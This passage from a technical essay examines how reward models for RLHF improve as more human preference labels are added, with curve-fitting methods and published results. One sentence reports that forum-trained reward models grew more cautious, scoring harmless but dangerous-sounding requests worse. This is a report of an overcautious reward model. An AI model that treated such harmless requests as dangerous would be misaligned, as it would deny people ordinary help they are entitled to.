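New prompts help most when the policy receives many kinds of request that the labels don't yet cover. Six comparisons among four lease summaries teach a reward model something about summarizing leases but very little about debugging code. More comparisons per prompt help when the reward model can already tell good answers from bad ones on a topic but misses finer differences, though they help less when the responses are nearly alike. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that, in experiments with simulated labels, comparing responses to different prompts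 gave better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt, especially when the responses to each prompt lacked variety.

Song and colleagues compared adding prompts with adding responses per prompt at a fixed annotation volume. With 12,000 prompts and two responses each, their smaller policy scored 52.8. Doubling the prompts raised the score to 53.8, while doubling the responses per prompt raised it to 55.3. They conclude that adding responses is the better use of annotation effort, but this depends on measuring effort in responses. Ranking four responses involves six comparisons, so the dataset with more responses per prompt had three times as many comparisons as the one with more prompts. The extra responses also came from other language models, and a reward model, rather than people, ranked the responses.

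It is safest to shrink the dataset the same way the purchase would enlarge it. If the new contract will cover new prompts, the developer should remove whole prompts. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of prompts this way using simulated labels. They went from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts in a fixed order, with 300 comparisons on each. Their smallest subset therefore covered only two prompts, and its result must depend heavily on which two came first. With so few prompts, trying several random prompt orders matters more than trying several seeds.

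The test set involves the same choice. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that, for the same number of test comparisons, accuracy predicted best-of-N results better when each prompt had more responses, though the benefit diminished quickly on a small budget. The extra responses made little difference to how well accuracy predicted PPO results.

### Cheaper training runs

Sixteen runs at each of five sizes, plus tuning, may cost more than the developer wants to spend on a forecast. The developer can save money by using a smaller language model in place of the real one, or by partial fine-tuning, which updates only a small share of the weights. Either method is useful if the gains from additional labels keep the same proportions, even if the error is higher.

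Gains measured on smaller models seem to be overestimates for larger ones. Shen and colleagues trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters and found that the larger ones improved less with each doubling of the data on all four datasets. On the safety dataset, the average gain per doubling ranged from 2.4% to 4.7% depending on the model. The datasets leveled off in the same order regardless of model size. A small model is therefore better for finding which domain still benefits from more labels than for estimating by how much.

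Partial fine-tuning may err in the other direction, because a model with few adjustable weights can stop improving sooner as labels are added. Kirin's simplest probe, which left the language model unchanged and only weighted its outputs, reached 61.5%, while a small neural network reading the same outputs reached 64.9%. More labels might do little for the simplest probe but still help the neural network.

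To check whether a smaller model can substitute for the full one, the developer can train the full model on 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 labels, with a few repeats of each, and compare its gains with the smaller model's. In the invented example, the full model gains 3.4 and then 2.2 points. If the smaller model gains 5.1 and then 3.3, it overstates both gains by half, and multiplying them by two-thirds corrects them. If it gains 5.1 and then 1.5, it levels off too early, and no single factor will correct both gains. Two label counts would not be enough to tell these cases apart. Even if the smaller model passes the check, it makes sense to use most of the full-model runs on 32,000 and 64,000 labels, because the gain between them is the closest evidence the developer has about the next batch.

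## How reward models have improved with more labels

The invented curve gained 1.0 point of accuracy from its last doubling of labels. A developer with a similar curve will want to know whether that gain is typical and whether any such curve has kept rising well past 64,000 labels. Published gains per doubling range from almost nothing to several points, and much of the variation comes from differences in training data and testing methods.

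### Summaries at OpenAI and chat at Meta

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the number of labels raised a reward model's validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. The OpenAI team paid people to compare short summaries of Reddit posts, then trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of these comparisons. Over the whole range tested, the gains come to roughly 3 points from more labels and 11 from larger models.

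At those rates, doubling the model's size helped about as much as tripling the number of labels. A developer with 64,000 comparisons would have to buy 128,000 more to get the same gain, assuming the trend holds that far. Labeling the original dataset had already taken thousands of hours.

The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all the labels came close to the accuracy of a single human. That was not necessarily the limit. The agreement rate in this summarization project implied an accuracy ceiling of 76–86%, so accuracy may have had much more room to improve.

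The reward models also generalized somewhat to a task for which they had no training labels. On summaries of news articles, the 6.7-billion-parameter model matched labelers' choices 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%).

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, extended the range of label counts about twentyfold. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained reward models of several sizes on the growing total. Larger models did better with a similar amount of data, and accuracy had not leveled off by the end of collection.

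Shen and colleagues describe this as improvement with as many as 2.9 million examples, which is the size of Meta's whole collection. The collection includes 1.5 million public comparisons, about a million of them from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each on its own mixture of data, so neither curve necessarily reached 2.9 million.

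The slope is harder to interpret because Meta added labels in the order it collected them. As the chat model improved, Meta gathered new comparisons on the latest version's responses and held out 1,000 examples from each batch for testing. If the curve uses those pooled tests, a reward model trained only on early batches was tested on responses from later chat models that were missing from its training data. Some of the rise would then come from training on newer responses rather than on more labels. That is still a reason to keep buying labels while the chat model is changing, but it doesn't show what doubling the dataset would do for a fixed chat model.

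Meta's labelers also recorded how much better the chosen response was. On helpfulness, the reward model was right on 80.7% of pairs marked "significantly better" and 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure, for an average of 63.2%. The average is this low partly because the test contains many close calls. *Llama 2* argues that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the policy. That seems reasonable, and a developer who agrees could plot those pairs separately. The paper's claim that a better reward model translates directly into a better chat model looks too strong given the policy-training results in *RewardBench 2*.

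### Four public datasets compared

The gain per doubling also depends on the dataset. Shen and colleagues compared four public datasets with 30,000 to 200,000 examples each. SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety, had the largest gain on its own held-out comparisons. The other three were HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness; LMSYS, which contains votes from Chatbot Arena; and UltraFeedback, in which language models wrote both the responses and the rankings.

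On the original RewardBench, more data often brought no improvement, and the choice of dataset mattered more than its size. At every size tested, UltraFeedback gave the best chat scores, HH-RLHF the best reasoning scores and SafeRLHF the best safety scores. Training on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF gave better safety scores than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

Most of HH-RLHF isn't about safety. By the counts in *Llama 2*, about a quarter of its comparisons concern harmlessness, so 140,000 examples would include some 37,000 on the subject. All 140,000 together were still less useful than 10,000 from SafeRLHF.

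Noisy labels may be part of the reason. When Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random, the predicted probabilities of reward models trained on HH-RLHF collapsed toward 0.5 faster than most, which they take as a sign that its labels were already noisier. HH-RLHF also contains many pairs of very similar responses, but this seems a weaker explanation, because at a fixed training size, picking pairs with less similar responses often helped the 350-million-parameter reward model but made little difference to the larger ones.

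The comparison suggests that more labels of the wrong kind can bring almost no improvement on the behavior a developer cares about. It does not show that 10,000 labels are always enough, because RewardBench scores correlated negatively with policy ratings in Frick and colleagues' experiment. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also reports that as open reward models rose from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench, they did not consistently improve on newer benchmarks.

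### Fifteen million forum votes

For *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues reached a much larger scale by using existing Stack Exchange votes. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, which gave about 15 million pairs, far more than any developer is likely to buy. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters in a single pass over the data and tracked log loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

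Three of the test sets were adversarial, meaning that the rejected answer read well but contained a planted error, drifted off topic or left something out. At every model size, loss on these sets fell as a power law in the amount of training data, so each doubling of the data cut it by a roughly constant percentage. The paper suggests that too little training data may explain why reward models so often score polished but wrong answers too highly.

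Six test sets were objective, with answers that a program or an answer key could check. Here the benefit of more data depended on the size of the model:

- The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of them.
- The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on one coding test and on instruction following, but got worse on harder tests, including graduate-level science questions.
- The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.

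A developer who had run only the smallest model would have concluded that training on the labels does not help a model judge correctness. Earlier results suggested that tests on small models overestimate the gains from more data, so a test on a small model can either underestimate or overestimate the value of more labels.

The remaining three test sets measured subjective preference, using Chatbot Arena votes, trained annotators' ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset, and judgments by GPT-4. Loss on these soon leveled off or rose, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

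Wang and colleagues think the main obstacle is style. On held-out forum pairs, the reward model quickly reached 82% accuracy when the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. With more training, accuracy held steady on the first group and rose slowly on the second. The early model had evidently learned that longer answers are usually preferred, and it needed millions more pairs to learn the exceptions. Stiennon's team had seen a similar bias. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the team's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the better version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

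As the forum-trained models relied less on length and formatting, they agreed less with judges who still favored both. Tests in which the reward models picked the best of 256 responses gave some support for this. On Arena Hard, a benchmark whose AI judge is instructed to value concise answers, results kept improving up to about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge has no such instruction, the 72-billion-parameter model did best at 0.6 million pairs.

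This explanation accounts for only part of the result. Adjusting the scores for length and formatting changed the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 results considerably and revealed an advantage for the largest model on most of the subjective tests. But loss still didn't fall with more training data, and the paper doesn't establish why. The adjustment also barely affected HelpSteer2, where loss had been flat too. That is a problem for the explanation because HelpSteer2 is the test closest to what a developer would buy from a labeling company.

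A simpler explanation is that none of the three subjective tests came from the same source as the training data. Accuracy on held-out forum votes did improve with more data and larger models. The flat curves therefore show that more votes from one group of people stopped helping to predict the preferences of another. They are poor evidence about whether more labels would help a developer who trains and tests on labels from the same team, following the same instructions.

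More data also made the reward model worse at one aspect of safety, judging harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game. Its loss on these requests rose late in training, while its recognition of harmful requests improved and then leveled off. Wang and colleagues interpret the rising loss as a sign that the model was growing more cautious.

### What forum pretraining leaves for paid labels to add

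Developers can also train a reward model on free votes first, then on the labels they pay for. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on three smaller datasets, starting either from an ordinary language model or from one already trained on the 15 million forum pairs. The table gives the style-adjusted accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter models in percent, first without and then with forum pretraining.

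| Test | HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Math answers | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Deliberately flawed answers | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Harmlessness | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

The paper describes all three datasets as human preference data, but it mentions trained annotators only for HelpSteer2, and language models produced UltraFeedback's rankings. It also reports gains as relative percentages, which makes them look larger than they would in points. For example, the 10.3% gain on math with HelpSteer2 is 7.2 points.

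Pretraining helped most where labels were scarce. On Chatbot Arena votes, 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs with pretraining gave higher accuracy than 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs without it. Pretraining also reduced the largest dataset's advantage over the smallest, from 3.4 points to 2.3 on those votes and from 9.4 to 5.8 on math. If the same holds for more labels of a single kind, paid labels will add less for a developer who first pretrains on free data, and a learning curve measured without pretraining will overstate their value.

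Much of the benefit came from the first 5 million forum pairs. With more pairs, accuracy on objective tests improved fairly steadily, while the subjective results fluctuated. The smaller differences in the table are about the size of the variation Kaufmann and colleagues saw between training runs, so a one-point change in either direction is weak evidence of a real difference.

The harmlessness row shows the same pattern as the four-dataset comparison. Without pretraining, accuracy was nine points lower with 800,000 pairs than with 7,000. The larger dataset was better on most of the study's other tests, so a developer looking at the overall average would probably have preferred it.

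### Newer curves

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, curation produced strong results with far fewer preference pairs. After training on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of an early version of the dataset, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored higher on average across six benchmarks than the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Those pairs were the start of a much longer training run, so a run planned for that number might have done even better.

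Reward models that write out their reasoning can level off much earlier. *CDRRM* (2026) uses one language model to write a rubric for each comparison and another to judge the two responses against it. The average score rose from 85.6 with 1,000 training examples for the rubric writer to 86.0 with 12,000, or about 0.1 points per doubling. The judge improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 examples, then stayed flat up to 20,000. The paper's explanation is that an explicit rubric makes the judge's task much easier to learn. Most of the knowledge in the rubrics is also probably already in the language models, which need examples mainly to learn the procedure. A developer using this kind of judge should not expect the same gain per doubling as with an ordinary reward model that outputs only a score.

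The training method can also affect how much a reward model improves from a given number of labels. Kaufmann and colleagues use extra information, such as how quickly a labeler answered, to estimate how strong each preference was. In simulations, their method matched ordinary training on the full dataset with 61–83% of the comparisons. That is a useful saving, though real response times are messier than simulated ones. Aouad and colleagues provide one of the newest curves, but they plot the quality of responses selected or produced with the reward model, so their findings belong with the results on trained policies.

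### Which comparisons are fair

The results that allow a rough gain per doubling show how little the raw figures have in common.

| Source | Training data | Test | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 8,000–64,000 comparisons of summaries | Same source | 1.1 points |
| Shen and colleagues | SafeRLHF | Same source | 2.4–4.7%, depending on the model |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, two passes | About 580–5,800 chat comparisons | Same source | 0.7 points |
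| Kaufmann and colleagues, three passes | The same | RewardBench 2 | 5.8 points |
| *CDRRM*, rubric writer | 1,000–12,000 examples | Benchmark average | 0.1 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 15 million forum pairs | Subjective preference | None |

The choice of test can change how much additional labels appear to help. Kaufmann and colleagues' runs with three passes, for example, appeared not to improve with more labels when tested on comparisons from the training source. Absolute accuracy also depends on the test. Meta's helpfulness reward model scored 63.2% on the company's own test, 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80.0% on a set of Reddit preferences. A developer whose model scores 70% therefore can't tell whether it has room to improve by comparing it with a model that scored 80% on a different test.

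To isolate the effect of the labels' source, Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums before choosing one. It scored 84.4 on RewardBench with Stack Exchange, 77.0 with Reddit and 69.0 with Quora. Topic seems to have mattered less than one might expect, because pairs from the mathematics board alone gave 83.3. Votes for a clear and correct mathematical answer may reflect qualities that people value in answers on any topic, while judgments about safety depend on rules that a reward model has to learn from examples.

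Noise makes each label less informative. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, the average label carries 40% as much signal, so averaging out the noise takes roughly six times as many labels (1 / 0.4²). If the test labels are equally noisy, a real gain of one point shows up as 0.4 points. A shallow curve could therefore mean that the reward model has little left to learn, or that both the training and test labels are noisy.

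Improving the labeling procedure can help more than adding labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared three procedures by having the same annotators work on three similar subsets, one with each procedure, and adding the results to the same starting data. The average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also had notes on the task and the qualities a good answer should have, and by 3.2 points when they followed a full protocol that also let them use search engines and AI assistants. Before the annotators' work, reward models trained on the three subsets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so chance could explain the 0.4-point gain but probably not the 3.2-point gain.

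The starting language model can matter as much as several doublings of labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained two 8-billion-parameter models on the same 26 million pairs, and the one based on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks while the one based on Qwen3 averaged 79.3. Within the Qwen3 family, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters added about 2.2 points per doubling of model size, close to what Stiennon's team found with far fewer labels. A developer planning to change the base model soon should measure how scores rise with more labels on the new one, because the change could help more than the next batch of labels and reduce how much that batch adds.

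The fairest way to estimate what buying more labels would add is to change only the number of labels and keep the base model, test set and labeling procedure fixed. The published curve from Stiennon and colleagues comes closest to this, though it covers one narrow task and models from 2020. A developer with tens of thousands of human comparisons and a test set from the same source could reasonably start with an estimate of about one point per doubling. The estimate should probably be somewhat lower for a modern reward model with 7 billion parameters or more, since larger models gained less per doubling in all four datasets that Shen and colleagues compared. For a test set from a different source, the estimate should be close to zero until the developer's own curve shows otherwise.

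By that guess, the invented developer's last gain of 1.0 point is ordinary. Even at a constant slope, the next two points would take another 192,000 labels.

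## Extrapolating the learning curve

The hypothetical developer's gain of one point per doubling beyond 64,000 labels is only a guess. A better forecast needs a formula for how fast the gains shrink, but several formulas fit all five measured points closely and give very different values for the next batch of labels.

### Formulas for a learning curve

Four forms of the curve are common. In each, n is the number of training labels, and the developer picks the constants a, b and c to fit the measured points.

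| Form | Error with n labels | Effect of more labels |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | c + a·n^(−b) | Each doubling removes a fixed share of the error above the floor c |
| Power law without a floor | a·n^(−b) | Each doubling removes a fixed share of all the error |
| Logarithmic | c − a·ln n | Each doubling removes the same number of points |
| Saturating exponential | c + a·exp(−bn) | Each extra thousand labels removes a fixed share of the error above the floor |

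The next label adds a/n points under the logarithmic form, so its value halves every time the dataset doubles. That value falls somewhat faster under a power law, and it soon drops to almost nothing under a saturating exponential.

A logarithmic curve eventually predicts an error below zero, so Viering and Loog call the form suspect, but this hardly matters over one or two doublings of the number of labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward-model accuracy as a straight line in the logarithm of the number of labels, rising about one percentage point per doubling if the logarithm is natural. But the paper describes this as a rough fit to helpfulness labels alone, and its results on another set of preference labels looked quite different.

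The power law with a floor is the default choice. Viering and Loog found that studies comparing several forms often favor it, though the evidence is weaker than its popularity suggests. One study they reviewed trained decision trees on 121 datasets. A saturating exponential fitted best on 64 of them and a power law with a floor on 13, but the study tested each form only on the points used to fit it. Viering and Loog conclude that power laws are no more than a good candidate. With preference labels, disagreement between labelers is a separate reason to include a floor.

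### Three fits to the invented example

Fitting three of these forms to the developer's five averages gives the following forecasts for 128,000 labels.

| Form | Fitted curve, error in % | Error at 128,000 | Gain from 64,000 to 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 26 + 120.3n^(−0.3) | 29.5% | 0.8 points |
| Power law without a floor | 59.1n^(−0.0607) | 28.9% | 1.2 points |
| Logarithmic | 52.31 − 2.005 ln n | 28.7% | 1.4 points |

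The constants in the first row are rounded. An exact least-squares fit has a floor of about 26.4% and an exponent of 0.32, and it predicts 29.6%.

The forecasts for the error differ by only 0.8 points, but the predicted gain is 70% larger under the logarithmic form than under the power law with a floor. A developer who requires a gain of at least one point would buy the batch only if they relied on the logarithmic form.

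The last column compares two points on the same fitted curve. Subtracting each forecast from the measured 30.4% instead would give gains of 0.9, 1.5 and 1.7 points. Those figures are too high, because the two simpler curves pass 0.2–0.3 points below the last measurement, and the subtraction would include that misfit in the gain.

The usual summary of fit would not warn the developer. R², the share of the variation between the points that a curve accounts for, is above 0.98 for all three. It is more informative to look at the residuals, which are the measured errors minus the fitted ones, in points:

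| Training labels | Power law with a floor | Power law without a floor | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +0.01 | +0.28 | +0.32 |
| 8,000 | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| 16,000 | +0.01 | −0.24 | −0.30 |
| 32,000 | +0.05 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 64,000 | +0.05 | +0.21 | +0.28 |

Both simpler forms misfit the data in the same way, with measured errors above the curve at the ends and below it in the middle. This means the gains are shrinking faster than either form predicts, so both probably underestimate the error at 128,000 labels.

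Noise could also produce that pattern. If each average has a 95% interval of plus or minus half a point, this much curvature would appear by chance about 3% of the time if the true curve were a straight line in ln n, and about 8% of the time if it were a power law without a floor. The developer therefore has fairly good reason to doubt the logarithmic forecast and weaker reason to doubt the forecast from the power law without a floor. The power law with a floor fits almost perfectly partly because the invented numbers are so smooth.

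A curve can fit the measurements decently and still be wrong. The best-fitting saturating exponential has a smaller total squared error than the logarithmic curve, and it predicts a gain of 0.04 points from the next 64,000 labels. But its floor is 30.55%, above the 30.4% the developer has already measured, so the developer can discard it without a statistical test.

The curves differ more when used to estimate how many labels are needed to reach a target error. Reaching 29% takes about 112,000 labels under the logarithmic curve, 124,000 under the power law without a floor, and 221,000 under the power law with one. Since the developer already has 64,000 labels, the largest purchase is more than three times the smallest.

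### What the points say about the floor

Most of this disagreement comes from the floor, which five noisy points barely constrain. With half-point intervals, a power law fits acceptably with any floor from zero to about 29.5%, so the gain from the next doubling could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.3 points.

The exponent is just as uncertain, because its fitted value depends on the floor. In the invented example, it is 0.06 without a floor and 0.3 with one. A developer therefore can't use an exponent from a published curve without checking whether that curve had a floor.

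Second labels on the test set provide separate evidence about the error floor. If two labelers agree on 74% of pairs, the formula for the accuracy ceiling implies that disagreement alone sets a floor somewhere between 15% and 26%. The reward model's own limitations can only raise it. With a floor of at least 15%, the power law's best fit gives a gain of at most about 1.1 points, so the developer can set aside the two higher forecasts. A few hundred second labels may improve the forecast more than several extra training runs.

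### Fitting, weighting and checking the curve

The standard method, least squares, picks the constants that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. For a power law without a floor, many people take logarithms of both the error and the number of labels and fit a straight line, as in the example. Viering and Loog point out that this minimizes errors in the logarithm, so the best fit in percentage points requires a nonlinear method. The choice of method changes the example's forecast by less than 0.1 points, but it can matter more when the error falls by a large factor.

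One approach to fitting the curve is to give more weight to the more precise averages. *SpiderNets* (2025), which trained image models to predict how much fear a picture causes, fitted saturating exponentials to results at seven dataset sizes and weighted each result by the inverse of its squared standard error. The smaller subsets counted for less because their results were noisier.

Another approach is to give more weight to the dataset sizes nearest the forecast. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Lucas, Acuna and colleagues, 2022) gave each point twice the weight of the next smaller one. In the invented example, such weights reduce the gain forecast by the logarithmic curve from 1.4 to about 1.2 points, because the curve then follows the flatter end of the data. But the forecast then depends heavily on one or two averages, which is another reason to concentrate the repeat runs on the largest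 sizes.

The developer can test a form by hiding the largest sizes, fitting the rest and comparing the forecast with the measurement. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026), which fitted logarithmic curves to ten training sizes of motion-sensor data, warns that its full-data point is not an independent check. In the invented example, the forecasts for 64,000 labels, where the measured error was 30.4%, are:

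| Sizes used in the fit | Power law with a floor | Power law without a floor | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 32,000 | 30.4% | 29.9% | 29.7% |
| 4,000 to 16,000 | 30.5% | 29.5% | 29.1% |

Both simpler forms underestimate the error, by 0.5–0.7 points when extrapolated over one doubling and by 0.9–1.3 points over two. If they underestimate it again at 128,000 labels, the true error will be above 29%.

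The power law with a floor has three constants, so it can pass exactly through almost any three points on a flattening curve. The second row therefore has no spare point for checking whether the form is right. With half-point noise, the forecast from those three points would have a 95% interval of about 3.5 points either way, so real data would rarely give a forecast as accurate as the one shown here. A developer who wants to test over two doublings needs at least two more sizes, such as 2,000 and 1,000, though very small training sets may follow a different pattern.

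### A large test of extrapolation

The invented example has only five points and a convenient ending. Lucas and colleagues ran a much harder test on seven computer-vision tasks, including recognizing objects in photographs and detecting cars in driving scenes. On most tasks they started with 10% of the full dataset, trained on several subsets of it and fitted four curve forms. Besides a power law with a constant term and a logarithm, they used an arctangent and an "algebraic root", which both level off. They then used each curve to estimate how much data a given target required, and simulated buying that amount. They checked whether it would have reached the target by drawing straight lines between the scores measured at larger dataset sizes.

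Forecasts made from 10% of the data were often useless. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labeled photographs, the typical error at larger dataset sizes was 24 accuracy points for the power law and 3 for the arctangent. When the forecasts used half the data, these errors fell to 5 and 0.7 points.

The more accurate curve still gave very poor estimates of how much data to buy. About 900,000 images were enough to reach 67% accuracy on ImageNet, but the arctangent fitted to the smallest subsets estimated about 4.5 million. On a task of mapping a road scene from above, it predicted more than ten times the necessary data. The curve is almost flat near the target, so a small error in predicted accuracy produces a large error in the estimated amount of data. Even when fitted to half of ImageNet, the four forms were off by 120,000 to 310,000 images.

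The power law usually erred in the other direction, recommending too little data on every task except one when the simulated buyer could buy only once. In the worst cases on five tasks, the buyer ended up with 43–58% of the total images needed. Those totals include the images held at the start, so the shortfall in new images was proportionally larger. When the buyer bought over five rounds and refitted the power law each time, it reached at least 85% of the requirement.

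Lucas and colleagues also tried a correction factor. They used CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, to find how many points to add to every target so that estimates from a given curve form never led them to collect too little data. They then added the same number of points to the targets on the other tasks. On ImageNet, with one round of data collection, the power law's worst result rose from 43% of the data required to 116%. On the road-mapping task, it rose from 58% to almost 25 times the data required.

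A correction learned on one dataset can therefore fail badly on another if the buyer uses it only once. With five rounds, refitting limited the error, and the corrected power law's smallest purchases were between 1.03 and about 2 times the requirement. A developer with several past labeling projects could calculate a similar correction from those projects' learning curves, and it would probably work better if the projects used similar prompts and labelers.

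More encouragingly, *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) fitted power laws to the performance of chest X-ray classifiers built on large pretrained models and found that the slope at only 50 examples correlated strongly with the level at which performance eventually flattened. This helps with ranking diseases by how well a classifier will do, but less with deciding how many labels to buy, because forecasts can rank every case correctly and still all be too high. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), a review of methods for medical studies, describes the accuracy of such extrapolation as variable.

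### Putting a range on the forecast

A bootstrap interval estimates how much noise in the measurements affects the forecast. The developer takes these steps:

1. At each size, draw as many training runs as there were originally, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw test prompts in the same way, using one draw for all the runs.
3. Recompute the averages, refit the curve and record the gain from 64,000 to 128,000 labels.
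4. Repeat a thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gains.

Resampling only a few runs makes the interval too narrow. With four runs per size, the bootstrap understates the standard error from training noise by about 13%. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2025) finds that 15 to 25 runs are enough for most purposes and that ten are still useful for estimating typical performance, though it studies intervals for repeated training runs rather than for fitted curves. The bootstrap also leaves out variation that the runs don't capture, such as which 64,000 labels the developer happens to have.

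A more serious omission is uncertainty about the form itself. With half-point noise in the invented example, the approximate 95% intervals for the next gain are:

- 0.4 to 1.3 points for the power law with a floor;
- 1.1 to 1.4 points for the power law without a floor;
- 1.2 to 1.5 points for the logarithmic curve.

The two narrow intervals come from the two forms that did worse on the hidden sizes. They are narrow because a formula with only two constants has little flexibility, not because those forms are more accurate. A developer who ran the bootstrap on the logarithmic curve alone would report a gain of 1.4 points with a narrow interval that excludes the 0.8 points estimated by the power law with a floor.

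An ensemble addresses this by fitting several formulas and using their lowest and highest forecasts as bounds. Lucas and colleagues tried it with eight formulas and a single round of buying. On image classification, the true requirement fell between the bounds more than 80% of the time. On one detection task, starting from 10% of the data, the bounds held 88% of the time, but on average they ran from 0.56 to 31 times the requirement, a range so wide that it is nearly useless for setting a budget.

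Adding functional forms also widens the bounds without necessarily adding information. It makes sense to drop any form that fails an obvious test, such as an exponential whose floor is above a measured error, and any form that clearly predicts poorly at label counts held out of the fit. The developer can then bootstrap the remaining forms and take the lowest and highest ends of their intervals as the bounds. In the example, this gives 0.4 to 1.4 points after the logarithmic curve is dropped.

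### Curves that are not smooth or do not keep falling

All of these formulas describe a smooth curve that falls steadily and flattens, but measured curves can take a lot of averaging to become smooth. Zhao, Liang and Zou (2022), in *Data Budgeting for Machine Learning*, tried to predict final performance on 383 tabular datasets, such as credit card applications, from as few as 50 examples. They had to average over about 500 random splits of each small sample before the curve stopped fluctuating. That much repetition is practical with the small decision-tree models they used but not with reward models.

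Zhao and colleagues' power law predicted final performance poorly from small samples. With 50 examples, it explained 17% of the variation, while a model trained on the learning curves of other datasets explained about half. With 200 examples, both explained about three quarters. The comparison is somewhat unfair to power laws because Zhao and colleagues fixed the ceiling at a perfect score. A developer who does the same with preference labels ignores disagreement between labelers and will probably overestimate the gain from more labels. Still, the result suggests that curves from similar past projects are valuable when a developer has few labels.

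More averaging doesn't help if the true curve has a different shape. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, measured learning curves for a range of standard methods on 72 carefully chosen tabular datasets, with 25 repeats at each size. They tested for two departures from the usual shape:

- the error rose significantly between some smaller size and some larger one, on 11.1% of curves;
- additional data helped more at a later stage than at an earlier one, on 10.3% of curves.

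At least one of these irregularities appeared in 14.3% of the curves. Up to 5% could be false alarms, but the tests were strict and probably missed some real cases. The irregular curves were much harder to fit. A power law's typical squared error was more than ten times as large when the curve rose somewhere.

The rate was 1.9% for gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, but 27.9% for simple neural networks. Standardizing the inputs, so that each has the same average and spread, largely solved the problem for the neural networks, though rescaling the inputs to a fixed range did not always help. Some of the networks' peaks came from an interaction between the training batch size and the dataset size. Yan and colleagues did not tune the settings at each dataset size, and doing so might have removed more of the irregularities. A developer who sees a bump in a reward model's curve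 should check the training settings before concluding that more labels do harm.

*A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) describes two ways the true average error can rise as examples are added. In peaking, the error climbs to a maximum and then falls again, typically when the number of examples is close to the most the model can fit exactly. A language model's output often contains about 4,000 numbers, so the error of a linear probe trained on it without safeguards against overfitting could peak at around 4,000 labels, the smallest size in the invented example. The error would then fall unusually fast, and the developer would overestimate the value of more labels.

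In dipping, the error falls as labels are added, then rises permanently. Dipping requires a model that can't represent the true pattern and a training objective that differs from the plotted measure. Reward models usually meet both conditions. A single score can't represent labelers with conflicting tastes, and training minimizes log loss while the developer may plot accuracy. These conditions are another reason to plot log loss alongside accuracy, though they don't guarantee a dip.

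### From images and tables to preference labels

None of these large tests used human preference labels, so a developer shouldn't take their numbers as error rates for reward models. Forecasts for reward models are likely to be more accurate, because these models start from a language model that has already learned most of what it needs, and their curves are usually flat enough that a bad forecast misses by one or two points rather than 24. The chest X-ray result, which also came from pretrained models, supports this.

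Other differences from image classification make preference curves harder to forecast. The gain in question is often only about one point, so an error that would hardly matter on ImageNet can reverse the decision. Labeler disagreement keeps the lowest achievable error well above zero, at an unknown level. Preference curves also have few data points, because each one requires expensive training runs. The image study's main lesson is that a forecast can be accurate about performance and still be badly wrong about how many labels to buy. This probably applies to preference labels too, because it follows from the shape of any flattening curve.

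Some existing learning curves for preference data are irregular. Shen and colleagues found that more labels sometimes lowered RewardBench scores, and in the forum-vote experiment the loss on harmless but dangerous-sounding requests rose late in training. In both cases the test data came from a different source than the training labels, so the results are stronger evidence against extrapolating benchmark scores than against extrapolating accuracy on held-out labels from the same team.

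Sudden improvements are also possible. In the forum-vote experiment, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pairs until about 12.6 million pairs, when it dropped abruptly and the size of the model's updates spiked. Wang and colleagues think the model had learned a more general representation of preferences. No curve fitted to the first 10 million pairs could have predicted the drop. But this happened once, in a single run, and it could have been an accident of the optimization rather than an effect of the amount of data, so the hope of a similar drop is not a good reason for paying for more labels.

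### How far to extrapolate

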